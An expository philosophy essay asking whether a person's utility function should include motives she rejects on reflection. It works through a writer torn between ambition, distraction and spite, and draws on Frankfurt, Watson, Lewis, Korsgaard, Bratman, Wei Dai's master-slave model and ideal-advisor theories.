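# Whether a person's utility function must include motives the person does not endorse

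## The question and the ideas it rests on

People often act on wants that they reject on reflection, such as a craving for a cigarette, an old grudge, or a compulsion to check the stove again. Economists, decision theorists and some researchers in artificial intelligence describe what a person values with a utility function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to outcomes that are better by some standard. Anyone writing such a function for a real person has to decide whether to include the rejected wants. People disagree about this, partly because they do not always have the same standard of what makes an outcome better in mind.

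Suppose a writer has a chapter due one evening. She has an ambition to finish a good book, which she endorses. She also has an urge for distraction, which she rejects tonight because of the chapter but would not mind on a free Sunday. And she feels spite toward a rival, which she always rejects. She can write, scroll through videos or post an attack on the rival. The table shows how well each option satisfies each motive, on a scale from 0 to 1.

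| | Write | Scroll | Post an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition (endorsed) | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Distraction (disowned tonight) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Spite (disowned always) | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| All three, added equally | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Ambition alone | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |

If every motive counts equally, scrolling ranks first, the attack a close second and writing last. If only ambition counts, writing ranks first by a wide margin and the attack is worth nothing. An intermediate option is to exclude only spite, because it is the one motive she never accepts. Scrolling then still ranks first, at 1.2 against 1.0 for writing, and the attack falls to 0.4.

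### What the numbers mean

The philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, complains that economists use the word "utility" in two senses. Sometimes they mean a person's good, or how well things go for her, and sometimes they mean the value of a function that represents her preferences, so that one thing has more utility than another if and only if she prefers it. In this technical sense, what a person most prefers has the most utility by definition. If she prefers revenge to everything else, revenge has the most utility, whether or not it is good for her.

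When the options include gambles, the utility numbers represent more than a ranking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences over gambles obey certain axioms, some utility function represents her as always preferring the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. On that reading, the 0.4 in the distraction row means that, judged by distraction alone, posting the attack is exactly as attractive as a gamble with a 40% chance of scrolling and a 60% chance of writing.

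The zero and the unit of such a function are free choices. Replacing every utility *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive, gives new numbers that describe the same preferences. With *a* = 50 and *b* = 10, the distraction row becomes 10, 60 and 30. The ratios between differences stay the same. On either scale, the step from the attack up to scrolling is one and a half times the step from writing up to the attack. This freedom causes no problem within a single row, but to add down a column, someone has to decide that one unit of ambition is worth one unit of spite. The equal weights in the table are a stipulation, and whether any rule for combining such numbers is better justified is a separate dispute.

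Each row looks like the preferences of a small person inside the writer. Some authors do describe the mind this way, and call a component with its own goal, such as a drive for rest, a subagent or a part. Kaj Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* models the mind as a collection of subagents with different goals and no straightforward hierarchy. It adds that many methods of aggregation (combining several agents' preferences into one ranking) fail to produce a consistent order. These components may not really be agents. When Scott Alexander's *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (2010) divided the mind into a conscious and an unconscious agent, one reader objected that acting against one's own judgement shows only that a person is sometimes conflicted, and is no evidence of two minds. The writer's table does not depend on who is right, because a row can stand for the preferences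 of a part or simply for how strongly one motive pulls her toward each option.

### Endorsement and akrasia

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of one of her own motives after she has thought about it. The writer endorses her ambition. Her spite is a disowned motive, one that moves her even though she rejects it on reflection. Endorsement can depend on the occasion, as when she disowns her desire for distraction on a working night but accepts it on a Sunday. If she also wants to be rid of the wish to hurt her rival, she has a second-order desire, which is a desire about her own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's hierarchical account of the will is built on such desires. Formal work uses the broader term meta-preference for a preference about which preferences to have or how much each should count, such as "Videos are fine, but the chapter matters three times as much."

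A person can fail to endorse a motive without rejecting it, since she may never have noticed it. Dylan Murray's *Hijacking Reason* (2017) discusses implicit biases, which operate below awareness and which most people would not endorse. Murray argues that these biases take control of deliberation away from what a person cares about and values. He also argues that some implicit attitudes are themselves values, so part of the self is unconscious. One could instead ask whether a person would endorse a motive if she had fuller information or more time to think, but this idealised endorsement is a different test and may give a different result. The writer's case is simpler than most because she knows all three of her motives.

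If she scrolls, she shows akrasia, which means acting against her own judgement of what is best. She meets each condition of Donald Davidson's 1970 definition, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008): she scrolls intentionally, she believes that she could write instead, and she judges that, all things considered, writing would be better. A wiki entry on akrasia by Bloom, Sotala and Nesov also gives procrastination as the standard example, and it describes two approaches to overcoming it. Some people recommend more willpower. Others try to resolve the inner conflict so that the person wants to do the task she reflectively endorses, and they often picture the mind as made of parts.

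Some philosophers, including Plato's Socrates and R. M. Hare in 1952, have denied that akrasia happens at all. Hare held that to judge sincerely "I ought to write" is to assent to a command addressed to oneself, "let me write", and that anyone who sincerely assents to such a command carries it out if she is able to. So he must say that the writer on her sofa either is psychologically unable to stop, or does not really judge writing to be better and only means that other people would say so.

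Hare's account would narrow the question about utility functions, but it fits the ordinary cases badly. If he is right, any motive that wins while the person is free to resist it agrees with her real judgement, which leaves only compulsions and motives that never win to argue about. In J. L. Austin's counterexample, a dinner guest calmly takes two portions of ice cream when there is one for each person at the table, with no loss of control. The writer may open the video app in the same way.

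In his own solution, Davidson still accepts that a person who judges writing to be better, without qualification, wants to write more than she wants to scroll. He says a judgement that writing is better *all things considered* is weaker, because it is relative to the reasons she has surveyed. She can hold it and still want to scroll more than she wants to write. If the sums in the table measure the strength of her wants, then 1.5 for scrolling and 1.0 for writing are consistent with a sincere belief that she should write.

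### Four uses for the function

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen objects to using a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, sum up his idea of what should be done and describe his actual choices (passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). Sen concludes that a person with no use for these distinctions must be "a bit of a fool". The same objection applies to a utility function. The problem of disowned motives requires separating four purposes: predicting what the person will do, saying what is good for her, saying what she has reason to do, and guiding someone who acts for her.

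Prediction is the easy one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the choice model that AI researchers use most often for people who choose well but imperfectly. It is called Boltzmann rationality, and it makes the probability of a choice *c* proportional to an exponential of its expected utility:

P(*c*) ∝ exp(β · E[U(*c*)])

When β is zero the person chooses at random. As β grows she picks the highest-scoring option more and more reliably. Setting β at 5, purely for illustration, and feeding in the writer's numbers gives these forecasts:

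| Motives in the function | Write | Scroll | Post an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5% | 59% | 36% |
| Ambition and distraction | 27% | 72% | 1% |
| Ambition alone | 98% | 2% | under 1% |

Suppose that all three motives drive her in this way, and that she attacks the rival on about one evening in three. A forecaster who leaves out spite will expect an attack about once in 76 evenings. One who counts only ambition will expect a chapter nearly every night. A predictive function therefore has to include every effective motive, meaning every motive that affects what she does. Her disapproval of a motive matters to the forecaster only as one more influence on her behaviour.

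A forecaster could keep ambition as the writer's only goal and treat the scrolling and the attacks as errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that people do depart from optimal choice in systematic ways. But they also cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler models does not let an observer tell a sensible division between goals and errors from an absurd one that fits the same behaviour, such as the hypothesis that people act to frustrate their own preferences. The forecaster has to include spite somewhere in the model, and calling it an error is a judgement about the spite that does not change the forecasts.

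People on every side can accept this. Those who say that only endorsed motives count can agree that spite explains the attacks, but they disagree with their opponents about the other three purposes.

The second use of the function is to represent what is good for the writer. Broome observes that economists usually assume a person prefers one thing to another exactly when it is better for her. He suggests they may think that a person's good consists in getting what she prefers, in which case satisfying a grudge seems to benefit her unless some further rule excludes it. Or they may think that people form their preferences by considering their own good, though that doesn't fit spite well. Endorsement is not a reliable guide to a person's good either. If the writer is exhausted, an hour of videos might do her more good than another hour on the chapter she believes in.

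A person's preferences can rank options in the same order as her good does without showing how much better one option is for her than another. Broome's example is a choice between one unit of benefit for certain and an even gamble on two units or none. If expected utility measured a person's good, the two would have to be equally good for her, yet the safe option may well be better. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that one could square von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility scale and describe the same behaviour as maximising the expected square root of utility. Fitting a function to the writer's choices between gambles would not determine how much better one evening is for her than another.

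What she has reason to do is a separate question. The better judgement she goes against when she scrolls is about the balance of reasons, and her own good is only one consideration in it. The attack would hurt the rival, which is a reason against posting it even if the writer would feel wonderful. Expected utility theory doesn't help decide which motives supply reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, and the table supports this, since the spite row is as coherent a set of preferences as the ambition row.

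Last, the function may guide someone who acts for her, such as a guardian, an AI assistant or a friend who has agreed to keep her phone until midnight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the view that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, partly because preferences change and conflict from one context to another. They propose that the system should instead follow the ideal of a good assistant. They also report that many papers on recommender systems, which choose what to show a user next, treat the item a user is most likely to engage with as the one she finds most rewarding. This uses a function suited to prediction for guidance. Such a system would show the writer more videos and, on a bad night, news of the rival.

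A helper also faces a different problem from the writer's. The friend holding the phone may be sure the writer has no good reason to scroll tonight and still think it wrong to keep the phone when the writer asks for it back.

### Wei Dai's master and slave

Knowing exactly how a mind works does not settle which of its wants to serve. A toy model in Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), posted on the online forum LessWrong, shows this with an agent whose workings are fully specified and so can be predicted. Dai offered the model as a test for anyone who proposes to extract a person's preferences and put them into a well-defined, rational form.

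The agent consists of two subagents, a master and a slave. The master stands for the unconscious parts of a human mind, and its terminal values, the things it wants for their own sake, are health, sex, status and power. The slave stands for the conscious parts and has sole control of what the agent does and says. The master steers the slave by giving it pleasure and pain and by rewriting its terminal values. The slave wants to feel pleasure, avoid pain, and get whatever else the master has made it want. It normally doesn't know about the master. For example, a slave whose master seeks status through mathematics becomes obsessed with number theory. One day it may suddenly feel that mathematics is a waste of time and go into politics and philanthropy, without knowing that the master has found a better way to gain status and power.

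The model is crude, but it reproduces some familiar features of people. The agent honestly says that it loves mathematics for its own sake, because the part that speaks cannot see the motive behind the love. It seeks power for altruistic reasons and often drops the altruism once its power is secure. It likes pleasure but does not want a machine to stimulate pleasure in its brain all day. The master has given the slave an aversion to this because doing so would gain the agent little status.

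Dai then asks whose preferences one should extract, and considers three candidates. One is master and slave together, treated as a single agent. The master's values then look like the true ones and the slave's like means to them, since any mind contains subroutines with assigned subgoals that nobody counts among its real preferences. This troubles Dai because the slave is supposed to be conscious and the master is not, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The slave also runs the agent's daily life and could rebel, for instance by building an altruistic AI and switching it on before the master could delete the altruism.

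Another option is to extract the utility function from the slave alone, but the slave's preferences change. Extracting them during the number theory years would give a function about theorems, while extracting them a little later would give one about philanthropy. Dai thinks the result should not depend on the timing. A commenter was less worried, and pointed out that people fall in love partly by chance and still want the person they love on reflection. That is a fair reply to the objection that the slave's preferences are random, but a weaker reply to the objection that they are unstable, because the master can change them again tomorrow.

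The remaining candidate is a compromise between the master and the slave, or an aggregate of their preferences as separate individuals. Dai attributes this position to the economist Robin Hanson but says he is not sure he understands the rationale for it. Hanson replied in the comments that the slave's values could be closer to the master's and would then need adjusting less often.

The writer does not fit neatly into any of these. A master that seeks status could have given her both the ambition and the spite, since a good book raises her status and an attack lowers her rival's. Extracting the preferences of the whole agent would then put status into her utility function and treat both the motive she is proud of and the one she is ashamed of as means to it. The slave's preferences would also differ from the ones she endorses. Pleasure is among the slave's terminal values, so the appeal of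 the videos would be included along with the ambition.

Dai divides goals by which part of the mind holds them, but whether a person endorses a goal depends on whether she approves of it after thinking about it. He notes that the model also leaves out akrasia. One commenter came close to raising the issue of endorsement by asking what would happen if someone told the slave about the master and asked it what should be done. Dai replied that he did not know and that this was one of his own questions.

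## Only endorsed motives count

The writer knows her motives and endorses some but not others, whereas the slave in Dai's model cannot approve or disapprove of the master's goals because it does not know about them. On one view, the writer's utility function includes only the motives she endorses, so it includes her ambition but not her spite, however strongly she feels it. People who hold this view regard a disowned motive as something that happens to a person, like a cramp, and not as one of her values.

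### Why a want might not be one's own

The case for the view begins with how it feels to have some wants. The philosopher Owen Flanagan, in *What is it like to be an addict*, writes that he wanted not to use, sincerely said so to his loved ones and mental health professionals, and repeatedly used anyway. He thinks this experience bears on whether an addict is acting at all, or is only the place where a series of events occurs.

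A want can be foreign to a person without being very powerful. In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) imagines a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The mother does not value drowning the child at all, rather than valuing it a little and the child's life much more. Watson makes the point with decision theory, in which a person gives each possible state of affairs an initial value before taking probabilities into account. He says the drowning has no positive entry, "however small", in the mother's table of values.

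These are passing impulses, but Watson thinks a lasting desire can be just as foreign to a person. He compares two men who abstain from sex. One sees some value in sex but has decided that a celibate life will be the most fulfilling for him, so he gives something up by abstaining. The other believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. He doesn't count them as even a weak reason for sex, so from his point of view he loses nothing by abstaining.

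An unwanted desire can still make its owner miserable, and Watson accepts that this gives her a reason to do something about it. But it is a reason to get rid of the desire, and satisfying it is only one way to do that. Tranquilisers or a cold shower might work as well. If the writer's only reason to post the attack is that it would calm her, a long walk that calmed her equally would be just as good.

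If a harmless pill could remove her spite for good, she would take it and feel that she had lost nothing. But she would refuse a pill that removed her ambition, even if the ambition keeps her awake, because without it she would stop working on a book she thinks is worth finishing. This comparison supports the view, but refusing such a pill can't serve as the definition of endorsing a motive. A man in love with a woman who will never love him might take a pill to remove the love and still think her company is one of the best things in his life.

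Someone who thinks only endorsed motives count can agree that the writer wants to hurt her rival and deny only that she values doing so. Alexander has made the stronger claim that urges are not preferences at all, but the view doesn't depend on that claim.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

The best-known theory behind the view comes from Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, such as the writer's desires to write, to scroll and to hurt her rival. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves a person to act her will.

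A person may have a second-order desire out of curiosity alone. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want to take it. The writer, however, wants her ambition to be the desire that moves her to act tonight. Frankfurt calls this kind of desire a second-order volition and thinks that having such volitions is what makes someone a person.

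Frankfurt illustrates this with three addicts who have the same physiological condition and equally irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does. Frankfurt grants that both desires are literally the addict's. But by siding with the desire to refrain, the addict makes it "more truly his own" and withdraws from the other, so he can sensibly say that the force driving him to take the drug is not his.

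Another addict may have the same conflict between craving and aversion without caring which one he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, someone with desires but no second-order volitions. He will be partly frustrated whatever happens, but he takes no side in the conflict, so he can neither win nor lose it. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would do what he could to restore his craving if it began to fade.

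These men have the same physical addiction. If only endorsed motives count, though, the craving belongs in the willing addict's utility function but not in the unwilling addict's. The wanton is a harder case. Frankfurt allows that he may be highly rational and deliberate carefully about how to get what he wants. His preferences might even satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so having preferences coherent enough to be assigned a utility function doesn't show that a person endorses them.

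Frankfurt's essay is about freedom and what it is to be a person, so getting a theory of value from it requires a further step. He says that a second-order volition expresses an evaluation only in the sense that it is a preference, and that someone may form one capriciously. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) notes that some philosophers use an account of which desires are a person's own to explain freedom or autonomy, while others use it to explain what she values. Anyone who relies on Frankfurt to decide what goes into a utility function is using his account to explain what a person values.

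### Lewis, Korsgaard and Bratman

David Lewis argues in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989, reprinted in 1999) that to value something is to desire to desire it. A thoughtful addict may desire his daze while wishing he did not, and may want to want a sober life that does not yet attract him. Lewis concludes that the addict values the sober life and not the daze. The definition needs some care because Frankfurt's physician also desires to desire the drug, though only as a means to understanding his patients. It can exclude his case by requiring that a person want the desire for its own sake. Lewis uses this account of valuing in a larger theory, in which something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions.

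Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) sets a stricter test for motives, on which a desire gives a person a reason to act only if, on reflection, she can endorse acting on it as a law for herself. Whether she can depends on what Korsgaard calls her practical identity, a description under which she values herself, such as author, friend or citizen. A writer, for example, might find that she cannot think of herself as a serious author and also let a grudge decide how she spends an evening.

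In essays from around 2000, Michael Bratman bases the test on self-governing policies, which are standing intentions about which of one's desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. The writer might have the policy "When I feel like hurting someone, I give that no weight." A motive passes if she has a policy of treating it as a reason and is satisfied with that policy, meaning that her other policies don't conflict with it. Bratman thinks such policies can represent her standpoint because they organize her life over time. A passing wish to be moved by spite might satisfy Frankfurt's 1971 test for a few minutes, but it would not be a policy.

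These tests do not automatically exclude spite. The table shows what would have to be true of the writer for her spite to pass each one.

| Account | A motive passes if | The writer's spite would pass if |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 1971 | she wants it to be the motive that moves her | she wanted spite to move her, for any reason or none |
| Lewis | she wants to want its object | she wanted, for its own sake, to want her rival hurt |
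| Korsgaard | she can reflectively endorse acting on it as a law for herself | she could accept hurting rivals as such a law |
| Bratman | she has a settled policy of treating it as a reason | she had a policy of favouring actions that hurt her rival |

Of these philosophers, only Korsgaard tries to show that nobody can consistently endorse spite. She argues that valuing anything commits a person to valuing humanity in herself and others. On the other three accounts, hatred that a person endorses counts as fully as anyone's love of music. The endorsement view excludes only the motives that a person rejects, so it can leave wicked motives in a utility function.

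### Watson's objection

Watson agrees with Frankfurt that people can be estranged from their own desires but denies that orders of desire explain it, because a second-order volition is simply another desire. If the writer's ambition and spite conflict over how she spends her evening, her wish to act on ambition is a third desire, and it is unclear why it should settle the conflict. She may not care about that wish, in which case she is a wanton about her second-order desires. Frankfurt could require a third-order desire in favour of the wish, but the same problem would arise for that desire, and so on without end.

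People can disown second-order desires as well as first-order ones. Watson describes people whose upbringing has left them with first-order attitudes they no longer accept, such as an aversion to divorce in someone who sees no reason to stay married. Similarly, a woman from a strict home might notice in herself a wish not to enjoy being idle and think the wish is silly. The wish is a second-order desire, but she sides with the enjoyment it opposes. Huckleberry Finn, whose conscience condemns his own kindness, is a famous similar case.

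Watson instead distinguishes valuing from desiring by their source. He contrasts a picture of practical reasoning he takes from Hume with one he takes from Plato. In Hume's, reason calculates probabilities and expected values but does not set the initial values, which come from desire. In Plato's, the judging part of the mind decides what has value and how much, and these judgements can move a person to act. A desire such as hunger or rage can arise and persist regardless of what the person judges to be good.

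Each person has what Watson calls a valuational system and a motivational system. Her valuational system is the set of considerations that combine with her factual beliefs to produce her judgements about what she should do, all things considered. Her motivational system is whatever moves her to act. The two overlap a great deal, because something that never inclined her to act would not be one of her values. But they conflict when she scrolls against her better judgement.

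Watson's account of her evening is more natural than Frankfurt's. She usually begins by asking what is worth doing tonight, not by inspecting her desires and choosing one to support. She decides on the chapter, and because of that decision she wants her ambition to determine what she does. For Watson, the second-order volition and its authority both come from the evaluation.

He admits that it is hard to say exactly what valuing is, but he suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends she would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. She must be calm because a desire can bias her judgement while it lasts. With the phone in her hand, the writer may sincerely say that an hour of videos is the best use of the evening, even though she thought otherwise at lunch and will again at breakfast.

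The regress does not arise in the same way for values. The writer can doubt any one of her ends only by relying on others, and Watson argues that she cannot reject them all at once, because she would have no point of view left from which to reject them. This explains why the questioning has to stop somewhere, but it doesn't show that it stops in a good place. In his introduction to the 1982 collection, Watson objects that the citizens of *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions, since Frankfurt's theory places no condition on where those volitions came from. He admits in a footnote that the problem applies equally to his own essay.

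Watson later conceded, in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), that people sometimes wholeheartedly do things they do not judge best, because those things are fun or thrilling. If the writer happily puts down her chapter to watch videos, knowing that she ought to finish it, she does not seem estranged from her desire to watch them. A utility function built from her judgements of worth would then leave out a motive that she embraces.

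### Whether Frankfurt's replies stop the regress

Frankfurt recognized in 1971 that we can always ask whether a person wants to have her higher-order desires too. He answered that when she identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises about whether she wants to want what she wants. Watson found this arbitrary because, if a decisive commitment is just a refusal to consider higher orders, it doesn't explain why the desire she stopped at has any special standing.

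*Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) contains a better answer. Frankfurt compares making a commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could go on checking the result forever, but it is not arbitrary to stop once he is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Likewise, a commitment is decisive if a person makes it without reservation, believing that further reflection would not change her mind.

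This answers the charge of arbitrariness, but the comparison with checking a sum is less helpful on the question of authority. Repeated checks support the answer to a sum because there is a correct total. The writer may be confident that more thought would leave her on the side of ambition because she sees that the chapter is worth finishing. In that case her judgement of worth gives her ambition its authority, as Watson said. Or she may be confident only because she knows she will have no objection, which shows that her commitment is stable but does not by itself show that it should overrule her spite.

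In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt bases identification on stability. A person identifies with a desire when she has a higher-order desire in its favour and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. *Desires and Beliefs* explains being satisfied as having no still higher-order aversion to the higher-order desire. Satisfaction is the absence of any restlessness or wish to change, and because an absence doesn't need endorsing, she doesn't need a further desire to endorse it.

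Frankfurt's appeal to satisfaction stops the regress, but it lets in some cases that it shouldn't. A depressed person may have no wish to change anything about herself because she has no energy for wishing. Frankfurt tries to exclude her by requiring that the absence of restlessness result from the person's understanding and evaluation of her own condition. But Watson had already objected that the hierarchy lacked evaluation. Bas Peeters similarly concludes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that the replies solve the infinite regress, but that identification is too strong and satisfaction too weak to be a criterion of personhood.

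Frankfurt seems to show how a chain of endorsements can end, but the order of desires alone does not seem to explain why endorsement has authority. A friend who only wants to know which side the writer is on can stop asking once the writer has considered the matter and has no reservations. Explaining why the side she takes should determine what counts as her values requires a further argument, such as Watson's appeal to judgement or Bratman's appeal to the role of policies in unifying a person's life. In a later lecture on taking ourselves seriously, Frankfurt (2005) also looks beyond the hierarchy of desires and traces people's decisive motives, and strict limits on them, to reason and love.

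### Rejecting a desire or only its timing

Whichever account of endorsement is right, people who say they reject a desire often don't reject it completely. The writer rejects her spite at any strength, but she objects only to the timing or strength of her urge for distraction, and she might be sorry if videos stopped amusing her on Sundays.

Watson distinguishes two ways in which desire and value can diverge. Someone may place no value at all on what she desires, like a mother with a sudden urge to drown her crying child in the bath, or she may value it less than the strength of her desire would suggest. He thinks cases of the first kind are "perhaps rare", but that the second kind exists even if one doubts the first.

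Frankfurt's 1970s essay *Identification and Externality* offers a practical way to tell the difference. Someone who wants to see a film and also to hear a concert will naturally go to the film if the concert is sold out. Someone else wants to congratulate an acquaintance but also feels a jealous wish to injure him. If he loses his chance to offer congratulations, he does not turn to injuring the man as the next best thing. The writer can apply the same test. If her laptop died and she could not write, she might well watch videos with a clear conscience, but she would still not want to post the attack.

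The earlier table either counted distraction fully or left it out, but distraction can also have a weight in between. If *w* is the weight she thinks distraction deserves, ambition has a weight of 1, and spite is left out, then writing scores 1.0 and scrolling scores 0.2 + *w*. Writing therefore comes first whenever *w* is below 0.8. On a Sunday with no deadline, though, an evening's work might matter only three-tenths as much to the book, which cuts the ambition row to 0.3 for writing and 0.06 for scrolling. If *w* is 0.7, scrolling then scores 0.76 in total and comes first.

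| Spite excluded, distraction at 0.7 | Write | Scroll | Post an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working night | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Free Sunday | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.28 |

The weight on distraction is the same on Friday and Sunday, and the function matches her judgement on both days, so she doesn't have to reject the motive on one day and accept it on the other. If she scrolls on the working night, distraction is motivating her with its full strength of 1 instead of the 0.7 she thinks it deserves, and she disowns only the excess. The attack still scores 0.28 because it would distract her, even though she gives no weight to hurting the rival.

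Many familiar complaints are of this kind. The sorting below is only illustrative, and a particular person might sort some items differently.

| A want that people complain about | What they usually reject | When they would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Watching videos tonight | Timing | On a free day |
| Staying in bed after the alarm | Timing | On holiday |
| A third slice of cake | Amount | At the first slice |
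| Fear of speaking in a meeting | Strength | Before saying something rash |
| Checking the stove a fifth time | Amount | At the first check |
| Craving a cigarette | Varies | For some smokers, after a good meal |
| Spite toward a rival | The desire itself | Never |
| The urge to hit an opponent | The desire itself | Never |

Five of the eight motives stay in the utility function, either at a lower weight or only on certain occasions. Two stay out, and whether the desire for a cigarette counts depends on the smoker. The urge to check the stove is also open to dispute, since someone with a compulsion may feel that the fifth check has nothing to do with ordinary caution. Still, the objection that the endorsement view would remove people's appetites and leave only their resolutions overstates how much the view excludes.

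Watson adds a reason for keeping the appetites. People value eating partly because they get hungry, and many would think it a loss to never feel hunger and to get their nourishment from tasteless capsules. Such a person endorses having the appetite as well as satisfying it, although she would have it whether or not she endorsed it.

A practical drawback of the distinction is that behaviour may not reveal it. Watson's two abstinent men make the same choices, but one gives sex a positive value that celibacy outweighs, and the other gives it none. To tell them apart, an observer would have to ask whether they had given anything up, or see what they did if celibacy were no longer possible.

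### What the utility function would contain

On this view, a function that represents what the writer values gives her spite a weight of zero, so no amount of humiliation for the rival adds anything. Even a small positive weight would in principle let a large enough humiliation outweigh the chapter. The forecaster's function still has to include her spite. The two functions don't contradict each other because they represent Watson's two separate systems, what she values and what moves her.

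Excluding a motive from the function is harder than excluding an outcome, because several motives can favour the same outcome. As Watson points out, knowing what someone wants does not tell us why she wants it. A person may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished or because she enjoys it. If the writer and her rival are both up for a prize, the writer's ambition and her spite both favour the outcome in which the rival loses. The function should give that outcome the value it has for her ambition and add nothing for the rival's disappointment. A list of outcomes and how strongly she wants each one is not enough to work out that value.

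Her spite can still affect the utility function indirectly. If it would spoil her evening unless she did something about it, it affects her comfort, which she endorses. Suppose the agitation lowers her utility by 0.3. Posting the attack might restore that 0.3, but so might the long walk, and the function should count the relief equally in both cases. She may also have an endorsed preference not to be a spiteful person, which would give the attack a lower score than if she were indifferent to her spite.

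The view that only endorsed motives count also needs qualifying for wants that people have never thought about, as most people have never asked themselves whether they approve of liking coffee. Frankfurt allows that a person's will can conform to her higher-order volitions without forethought, as when someone who wants to be kind is naturally moved by kindness, but a taste for coffee may have no such volition to conform to. A strict version of the view would exclude that taste. It would also give an empty utility function to young children and animals, which Frankfurt classes as wantons, and that is absurd if the function is meant to show what is good for them. It seems better to count a want unless the person rejects it, but then the view no longer requires actual endorsement, and it counts all of a wanton's cravings.

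A person who has thought hard and still cannot take a side poses a different problem. Frankfurt says that someone whose second-order desires are in unresolved conflict is in danger of having no second-order volition, since he has no preference about which first-order desire should win. If the conflict is severe, it may paralyse him, or his will may operate "without his participation". Watson allows that a person's standpoint can contain conflicts that cannot be resolved, and is inclined to think that if the split is deep enough, having more than one standpoint amounts to having none.

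Suppose the writer suspects that her ambition is just vanity. On some days she wants to be rid of it, on others she endorses it, and no amount of thought settles the matter. With distraction at 0.7 and spite excluded, there are two candidates for her utility function on a working night, one that includes ambition and one that doesn't.

| | Write | Scroll | Post an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition counts | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
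| Ambition does not count | 0 | 0.70 | 0.28 |

Both candidates rank scrolling above the attack, so that much of her ranking is settled. They differ on where to place writing. Averaging them would mean deciding that she half endorses her ambition, which she has not decided herself. Letting the stronger desire win would be worse, because the endorsement view was meant to prevent a desire's strength from settling what she values. Her ranking therefore remains partial. A forecaster may still be able to predict what she will do tonight, but no complete utility function represents what she values until she takes a side.

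## What a person would endorse under better conditions

If the writer cannot tell whether her ambition is vanity, she could find out more about herself before taking a side. If she has already taken a side, it may be the wrong one. People sometimes approve of a motive because they have their facts wrong, decided in a hurry, or deceived themselves about what the motive is. The Arbital article *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes he is acting out of the goodness of his heart. If he could see a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. Until then he endorses the ban, so a test of actual endorsement includes it in his utility function.

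Many defenders of endorsement therefore appeal to idealised rather than actual endorsement. Loeb (1995) describes two intuitions behind such theories. A person's good seems to depend on what moves her, and her fully informed motives seem better than her uninformed ones. Idealising fits both intuitions, because the standard still comes from the person but she can be mistaken about it.

### Four procedures

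In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they bear on what she wants. The facts are those that the science of her day accepts, and nobody may add praise, threats or loaded language. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this treatment. Suppose the writer's spite began with a cruel review that she wrongly thinks her rival wrote. Each time the grudge came back, she would remind herself who really wrote the review, and the grudge might weaken, as a fear of dogs weakens in someone who keeps meeting gentle ones. If the spite survived, it would count as rational even if she hated it, because the test does not depend on her approval.

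One problem with asking what a person would want if she were fully informed is that full information changes what she needs. A LessWrong post that crazy88 co-wrote gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. It makes sense for her to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would already know, so she wouldn't want to. Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. On this view, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. In another paper from that year, Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. Rosati (1995) gave the name "Ideal Advisor"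 to views of this type, including Brandt's.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith holds that a person has reason to do what her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual circumstances. Her fully rational self has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has deliberated well, which includes making her desires more coherent and unified. Smith later adapted Watson's example of the squash player to show how this works. A fully rational loser would cross the court and shake the winner's hand. The actual loser is so angry that he would hit the winner if he got that close, so his rational self would advise him to leave. His rational self takes the urge into account as a fact about him but doesn't treat it as a reason to hit anyone.

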